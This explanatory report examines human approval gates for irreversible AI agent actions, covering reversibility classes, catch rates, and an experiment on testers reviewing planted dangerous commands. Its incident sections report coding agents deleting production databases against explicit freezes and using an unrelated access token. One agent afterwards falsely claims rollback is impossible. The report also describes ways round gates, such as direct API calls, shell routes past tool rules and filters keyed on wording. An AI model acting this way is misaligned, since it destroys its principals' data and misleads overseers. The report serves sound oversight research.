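# Human approval of irreversible AI actions: decision points, written reasons and delay before sign-off

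## How an approval gate works and how its value is measured

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that let it run commands, edit files, query databases, send messages and make payments. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, and a common safeguard is to have a person approve them before they run. The point at which the software stops and waits for approval is an approval gate, and the person who responds is the reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working.

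Whether the reviewer at an approval gate catches a mistake depends on which actions the software sends for approval, what the request shows, how many requests came before it, and how much time the reviewer has.

### What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at great cost. The definition includes cost because most troublesome actions fall between easy to undo and impossible to undo. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort agent actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the traveller can cancel for a fee, so it is classed as compensable. The fourth class, irreversible, covers actions for which no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, such as a settled payment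 or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes. Their extra class, "hard to recover", covers actions that take another person, an outside process or open-ended effort to repair, including changes to access rights and credentials. They say exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party that acted already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state, which is why a backup can't undo a leak.

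Whether a sent email counts as irreversible depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues treat it as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their top class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and estimates that 0.8% of the agent actions sampled from the company's public interface appear irreversible. A language model classified the actions, and a narrower definition would presumably give a smaller number. Even a small percentage can amount to many irreversible actions, because agents take so many actions overall.

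Other actions can be undone, but undoing them can destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This recovered the original byte for byte in all four test files but erased the second writer's work each time. Similarly, dropping a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added since.

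Everyday errors also vary in how reversible they are. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the company's web-browsing agent, running without safeguards, attempted 100 tasks of the kind expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A user could restore the labels by hand if they remembered which message had which. The reminder is easy to correct before the day of the missed dose, but correcting it later doesn't help. These examples support treating reversibility as a matter of degree, as *POLAR* (2026) does by giving each proposed action a graded score.

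### The gate, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent decides to delete inactive accounts. It must first propose an exact action, specifying the tool and every argument, such as deleting from a particular table all accounts with no login since a given date. "Clean up old accounts" is too vague, because a reviewer who approved it could be approving many different deletions. In the middleware of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the approval check happens after the model responds and before any tool runs.

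Next, a rule determines whether the action needs approval. LangChain lets developers list the tools that require a decision and add a test on the arguments, so that a deletion in a scratch table might go ahead while one in the customer table waits for approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers. Low-risk reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advises against leaving this sorting to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because the same text could mislead both. Fixed rules can also misclassify actions. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning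 with SELECT looks like a harmless read but can call functions that do more than read. Their classifier treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible.

A reviewer can catch only the actions that the gate's rule pauses. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two public benchmarks and counted where different rules would have paused the agent. They used 1,209 harmless runs and 29 runs in which they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that stopped only high-severity calls would have interrupted the harmless runs 1,087 times and paused 9 of the 29 attack actions. Stopping every call that writes something would have interrupted the harmless runs 1,895 times and paused 18 attack actions. A third rule, which also stopped any call that could send data out once the agent had read some, would have paused all 29 with only nine more interruptions. That gain depends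 entirely on counting web page fetches as possible leaks, and without that assumption the third rule would have paused 18.

Once the rule applies, execution halts. LangChain saves the agent's state so the run can resume later. AWS recommends setting a time limit for the reviewer's response and, if nobody responds by then, escalating to a second reviewer or applying a safe default, which is typically to block the action.

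The reviewer then sees the request, which AWS says should contain a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. AWS describes showing only the proposed action, without context, as a common mistake that turns review into a formality. For the account deletion, a reviewer would want to know how many accounts match the date and whether a backup exists, neither of which the command shows.

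In LangChain, the reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments or reject it with feedback. There is now a fourth option, "respond", for tools that ask a person something. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. A large edit to the arguments can also lead the model to change its approach and run the tool several times.

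The approved version should then run, but this can go wrong. According to LangChain's documentation, the test on the arguments runs again when the agent resumes, and if the result has changed, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's decision, even if it was a rejection. The data may also change during the wait. If the deletion selects accounts by date of last login, the accounts that match at noon may differ from those the reviewer saw in the morning.

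Finally, the software writes the decision to a decision log, a lasting record of what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, who decided, when and why. AWS asks for the log to include the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and the reason for it. The recorded approval is called the sign-off.

### What current products do

Products differ in what triggers the gate. In OpenAI's browser agents, the model triggers it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before finalising an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On some sensitive sites, OpenAI added a "watch mode", which pauses the agent whenever the user goes inactive or leaves the page. Operator refused certain tasks outright, such as banking transactions. OpenAI still lists confirmations and watch mode among the safeguards of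 Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent.

An approval gate of this kind works only if the model asks for approval, so OpenAI measures how often it does. Across 607 test tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% overall for Operator's successor, and between 99.9% and 100% for payments, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages. These figures don't measure how users respond. OpenAI also credits confirmations with cutting the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If an agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to reject about 98% of the mistakes they are shown to reduce actual harm by that much.

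Amazon's Bedrock Agents trigger approval in the software and offer two levels of user involvement. Under "user confirmation", the application shows the function's name and values and asks yes or no. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* specifies that CONFIRM runs the function and DENY does not. Under "return of control", the agent hands the whole call back to the application, which can check, change or drop it. AWS demonstrates both with an agent that helps employees request time off. An employee who spots a wrong date can only say no under user confirmation, but under return of control the application can let the employee correct it.

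Coding agents decide whether an action needs approval by where it takes effect. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a confined area of the computer, and by default asks before it reaches outside. OpenAI describes settings that range from asking before any command that is not on a trusted list to never asking. The user can either answer these requests or have a second AI agent do so. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates review by a second agent with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

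Anthropic has made the same change to Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 2026 an automated check would replace action-by-action approval for new sessions on most of its plans. The product returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Wang and colleagues had written that none of the systems they surveyed in April relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe, but that description was soon out of date, at least for routine actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so human approval seems to be increasingly reserved for cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

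### Older rules about two people

Requiring a second person's consent is much older than AI agents. Crews of Minuteman nuclear missiles follow a two-person rule. Both officers must agree that a launch order is valid, and each must turn a key. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks have a maker–checker rule, under which one employee enters a transaction and another authorises it. In an approval gate, the agent is the maker and the reviewer is the checker, though some organisations add a second human checker for their riskiest operations.

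An approval gate can lack protections that these other controls have. The US Air Force's version of the rule requires each person to be able to recognise when the other follows an incorrect procedure. Someone looking at an unfamiliar shell command may not be able to do this, and Trębacz and colleagues name lack of expertise as one reason users approve commands they do not fully understand. A bank's maker also works at human speed, which limits how much the checker has to read.

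### Why reviewers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. At an approval gate, the suggestion is the proposed action, often with a fluent explanation attached. If there is no warning, a reviewer may assume that the software has checked and found nothing wrong.

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after answering many similar requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Wang and colleagues note that one instruction to a coding agent, such as reworking a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work. Tired reviewers also grant standing permissions that let later commands skip review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a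 sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had permitted every command beginning with "python", which lets through almost anything. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations but wants each one tied to a specific command, form of argument or resource.

Automation bias and fatigue need different remedies. Fatigue builds up over many requests, so sending fewer should reduce it. This may do little for automation bias, which can affect a reviewer's judgment on even the first request of the day. Sending fewer requests could even make the bias worse if reviewers come to assume that an earlier filter has already removed anything dangerous.

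### Three additions to the gate

A written rationale is the reason a reviewer must write down before their decision takes effect. It is meant to prevent reflexive approval, where the reviewer clicks without having formed a view. A reviewer who writes that the accounts have been idle for three years and that last night's backup is complete must have either checked both facts or made them up. The requirement fails most obviously when reviewers paste a stock phrase into every request.

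A rejected alternative is an option that someone considered and turned down, recorded with the reason. An approval request presents a single proposal as a yes-or-no question, which can lead the reviewer to judge only whether it is acceptable and forget other ways to reach the goal. The company could archive the idle accounts, for example, or disable them for a month and see whether anyone complains. A reversible option is harder to overlook if the record has to include such alternatives.

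Review delay is time deliberately added before an action runs. A delay between detection, when a person or system flags that something needs a decision, and sign-off is meant to prevent haste. A delay between sign-off and execution leaves time to cancel if someone notices a mistake just after approving. Either delay allows more harm if the harm grows during the wait.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

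Two numbers describe how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of harmless ones the reviewer rejects. Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless.

In a hypothetical case, an agent submits 10,000 proposals, 10 of which are harmful. The reviewer has a catch rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 2%.

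| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All proposals | about 205 | about 9,795 | 10,000 |

The reviewer lets five of the ten harmful actions run and blocks about 200 harmless ones, so only one rejection in 41 stops anything harmful. The reviewer approves just under 98% of proposals, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping. A perfect reviewer, who rejected only the ten harmful proposals, would approve 99.9%, and so would one who rejected ten harmless proposals and approved all the harmful ones.

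The arithmetic behind this is short. If *h* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*].

With *h* at 0.001 and *f* at 0.02, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate only from 98.0% to 97.9%. When harm is rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often the reviewer rejects harmless requests. A reviewer who rejected every fiftieth request without reading any would also approve 98%, and would catch one harmful request in fifty. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99% of the actions in its snapshot, but neither figure shows whether the harmful actions were the ones refused.

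The catch rate also covers only the actions that reach the reviewer. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the write-based rule paused 18 of 29 dangerous actions. A reviewer who caught half of those 18 would stop nine, so the gate as a whole would catch 31% of the 29.

To measure a catch rate, testers need to know which proposals are harmful, and ordinary use supplies few harmful ones. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer would have to review about 100,000 to see 100 harmful ones. Testers therefore place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real proposals. With 100 seeded errors and a true catch rate of 50%, the measured rate will usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate.

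The result still depends on which mistakes the testers chose. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewing agent on synthetic dangerous actions, a method similar to seeding. Some of these actions came from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent. The reviewing agent denied 99.3% of these when the attacks involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering, mostly because the reviewing agent let through cases it judged not serious enough to stop.

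## Coding agents that deleted production data

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite written rules meant to prevent this. Nobody saw the command before it ran in either case. Amazon and the press disagree about the agent's part in a third case, an outage at the company's cloud business in December 2025.

Programmers call the live system that customers use "production". They normally test changes in separate copies, called development or staging environments, where a mistake does little harm.

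### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, began writing about it on 12 July 2025 and was delighted at first. The app he was building held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that the project's instruction file contained the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". At 4:26 a.m. the agent got empty results from some database queries. Without asking anyone, it ran `npm run db:push`, a command for updating a database's structure, and dropped every table. Lemkin posted about the loss on 18 July.

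Nothing in the software prevented the agent from deleting the live data. SaaStr later explained that the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which the company hadn't realised. The agent's ordinary permission to work on the app therefore also let it delete the live records. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) places Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings next to a complaint about invented records, so some of the warnings may have been about those records instead.

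Afterwards the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and by 19 July the data was back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. The error matters for approval gates because a reviewer will often want to know whether an action can be undone, and the agent is the easiest source to ask.

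Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also admitted to panicking and to breaking the instruction to wait for human approval. The admission is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to questions and was also wrong about the backups after the deletion. It is clear even without the admission that the agent broke the instruction. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

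Within 72 hours of the deletion, by SaaStr's account, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases gives more protection. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. At that point Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the live system and waits for the user's approval. The user still has to pay attention, because a renamed column loses its data if the user does not confirm the rename when prompted.

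### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for rental businesses, mostly car hire firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the loss. On Friday 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

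Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could delete anything else. Crane blames Railway, saying that every token carried full powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but that this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that Railway's API carried out the request immediately, with no confirmation. Someone deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

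PocketOS also had written rules. The one the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. Anyone who relies on such rules has to foresee the forms an irreversible action might take, and the model may still not apply the rules.

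More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The loss turned out to be reversible, but a reviewer asked to approve the deletion on Friday could not have known that.

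Railway has since extended the website's 48-hour hold to deletions requested by programs. The hold gives people time to undo a deletion but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

### Requested and enforced gates

Replit's user and PocketOS had both told the model in writing to get permission first. Such an instruction is a requested gate. It sits in the prompt or a project file, and the action runs unless the model stops itself. An enforced gate is part of the software or permission system and blocks the action until a person approves it, whatever the model does. Crane makes the same distinction, calling the written instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

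*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from (a few reports involve both). Instructions can drop out during long sessions, when the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room. A better model alone would not prevent this loss, because the instruction would still be missing from its working text.

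Training a model to ask for approval is a stronger safeguard than an instruction in a project file, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ask. OpenAI trained Operator this way, and in the company's tests Operator did not always ask.

An enforced gate works only if it covers every route to the same result. Railway had built protections into its website, but the agent bypassed them by calling Railway's API directly. Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap in 77 of their reports. The harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, can apply rules to the agent's built-in tools for reading and writing files. Those rules don't apply to shell commands, so if the harness denies a read through the built-in tool, the agent can still print the same file from the shell.

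Many harnesses filter shell commands by their wording. Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports in which this approach failed. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, leaves many other commands that can delete them. In a case outside their study, the command `npm run db:push` emptied Lemkin's database. A filter looking for "delete" or "drop" would have missed it because it contains neither word.

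Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name seems too weak, since an agent that can send a deletion request can usually also fill in a name. A message to someone's phone is a better barrier as long as the agent can't access the phone. Replit's simpler fix is to give the agent no permission to change the live database, so a person has to make the change or publish it.

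### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

An enforced gate can also be switched off, or never apply to the person using the agent. One of these may have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

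Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in a single region. A Reuters report carried by The Standard places that region in mainland China. The Financial Times also described a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company. Too little is public to reconstruct the second outage.

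The two accounts of the December outage agree more than their tone suggests. In both, an engineer had broader permissions than intended and the agent used them. When Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, it disputed that they were to blame without denying Kiro's part in the events.

It is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. AWS told The Decoder that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. The engineer may have turned off the prompts for this kind of action, or may have seen a prompt and approved it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the first possibility better. A clearer prompt would help only if someone was reading the prompts.

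None of these accounts mentions lost data, so the damage seems to have been the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the agent then inherits it, the agent may carry out a deletion that neither of them has reviewed.

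Amazon was again in dispute with the press in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in this case an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An approval prompt might not have helped, because a person was already making the decision based on wrong information.

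### What 290 reports add

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were issues filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code and reporting bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

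Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 reports, users had let the agent's actions be approved automatically. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "YOLO mode", in which the agent never stops to ask. They attribute users' habit of auto-approving to the number of prompts, which can reach the hundreds in one session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside that script run. The two counts add up to more than 105 because some reports involve both problems.

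Therefore, in most of the failures that the study links to user review, someone had switched review off rather than read a request and misjudged it. Better wording on the prompt would not help those users unless it also persuaded them to turn the prompts back on.

In 40% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, nobody could fully repair the damage, and in another 29% the repair took substantial effort. On this evidence, Lemkin and Crane were fairly lucky to get their data back.

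Zhong and colleagues propose moving the user's decision to a point where the results are visible. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, modified, renamed or deleted, and commits or discards the changes. The agent cannot commit them itself. YoloFS still asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because discarding changes cannot undo a read.

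In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, and YoloFS held them for the user to accept or reject. The tests don't show that users would notice the damage. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual 99% success rate. It protects only files, so it would not have stopped the request that Cursor's agent sent to Railway.

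These incident reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate, the share of harmful commands that reviewers reject, because a developer who rejects a command that would wipe a folder has little reason to report it. For example, reviewers who wrongly approved 31 harmful commands would have a catch rate of 50% if they had rejected 31 others and 95% if they had rejected 589, but the incident reports would look the same in both cases. The reports also leave out harmless commands, so they can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate.

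The same gap makes it hard to compare tools or ways of working. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product or how readily they file bugs. The 80 auto-approved cases also can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because people who did so and lost nothing would rarely have written a report.

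## An experiment with 1,053 testers of a coding agent

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that used planted commands to measure a catch rate, which incident reports can't supply. Each of 1,053 people working with a coding agent received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

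### How the experiment worked

A research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study and gave them a test environment, so none of them was handling their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

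The automated check was Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether to allow each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. With 1,053 testers, the overall figure of 13.6% is accurate to within about two percentage points. The decline is less certain because Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage or say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

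### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

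If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the reviewer to run, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. Adding the reviewers would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to answer every prompt.

The gain is small partly because the testers' catches overlapped heavily with the classifier's. They rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it missed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

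A reviewer who can overrule the classifier could do harm. If testers had had the final say on the 937 blocked commands and answered as they did in the experiment, they would have let 800 of them run. That figure is probably too high, because people would probably be more careful with a command that a classifier had just blocked. Claude Code does sometimes let users overrule a block. It usually looks for a safer route first, but it sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead. Anthropic has removed this option for sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. To do that, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

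### The classifier's own mistakes

The experiment measured only the response to dangerous commands, so it produced no false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier. Anthropic's earlier engineering post gives some figures for an older version of the classifier. Among 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, that version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because this sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%.

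Both figures reflect a deliberate trade-off. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. This step wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. The classifier then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged, which removed nearly all the false rejections but also released some actions that the first step had correctly blocked.

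In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking for tidier code changes and has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A planted command is probably an easier case, because the session is unlikely to contain anything that resembles consent to it. The 89% may therefore overstate how well the classifier handles an agent's ordinary overreach.

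An independent test supports this suspicion. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests did not specify which jobs or files the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's classifier blocked 19 of the 52 actions that stayed within the permitted targets and let through 13 of the 24 that went beyond them. The equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex let through 78 of 84. The samples are small and the checks are inconsistent. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 actions, the classifier missed 10 one time and 16 another.

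Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and project. For the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false rejection rate from 42% to 2%. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the original request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a better classifier would not have had those rules to apply. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action, which suggests that clearer requests can prevent some of the actions a gate is meant to stop.

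A good human reviewer might know the missing rules. Someone who runs a project can often tell which files belong to a colleague without anyone writing it down. Anthropic's testers were working in an unfamiliar environment and had little such knowledge, so the experiment removed the main advantage a person could have over the classifier. Yang and colleagues tested no human reviewers, so their study doesn't show whether people use that knowledge when clicking through prompts.

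### Prompts, plans and the place of the decision point

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. But when the agent presents a plan for approval before starting, users reject it 39% of the time.

One reading is that people review better when the software asks them about the whole approach. They see the plan before the work begins, when they still have the goal in mind and no half-finished task they might hesitate to interrupt. The plan is in ordinary language, and they review it only once, while they might have to review fifty commands. If this reading is right, designers should make the plan the main decision point and ask about fewer individual commands.

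The difference in rejection rates doesn't prove this. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design or thinking of another feature. Plans may also be wrong far more often than commands, in which case an equally careful reviewer would reject more of them. And people who ask for a plan have already chosen to review one. A fairer test would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for some reviewers and in a command prompt for others, then compare how often each group caught it.

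An agent can depart from even a carefully reviewed plan. A plan for the routine work PocketOS's agent was doing would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving the plan could make such developers less attentive to the commands that follow. Plan approval seems most useful when the software also stops any irreversible action the plan didn't include.

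Many commands no longer reach a person for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Users' habit of auto-approving commands also contributed to many of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. Because of this habit, the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no check at all.

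### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to data analysis. A language model scored each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level tested.

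These are percentages of flagged sessions. Converting them into the risk of an ordinary session would require knowing how often each kind was flagged, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Suppose there were a million sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 in auto mode. There would then be 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, making auto mode the riskier of the two. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be more than twice as safe.

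Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Developers working on production systems may have kept manual approval because their mistakes could do serious damage, which would make manual sessions look worse. Standing permissions may also have let some harmful actions in the "manually approved" sessions run without a person seeing them. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

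### How far the experiment applies to real work

The testers had no stake in the code and were presumably keen to finish the session, so they had less reason to read the commands than a developer guarding a live system. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The low catch rate is therefore hard to dismiss, even if the exact figure would differ elsewhere.

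Developers' accounts of their own behaviour are more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee, with a deadline three hours away, said they read nothing and shipped the code once it worked. People can't easily report what they failed to notice, so the survey is better evidence of how they approach prompts than of how many mistakes they catch.

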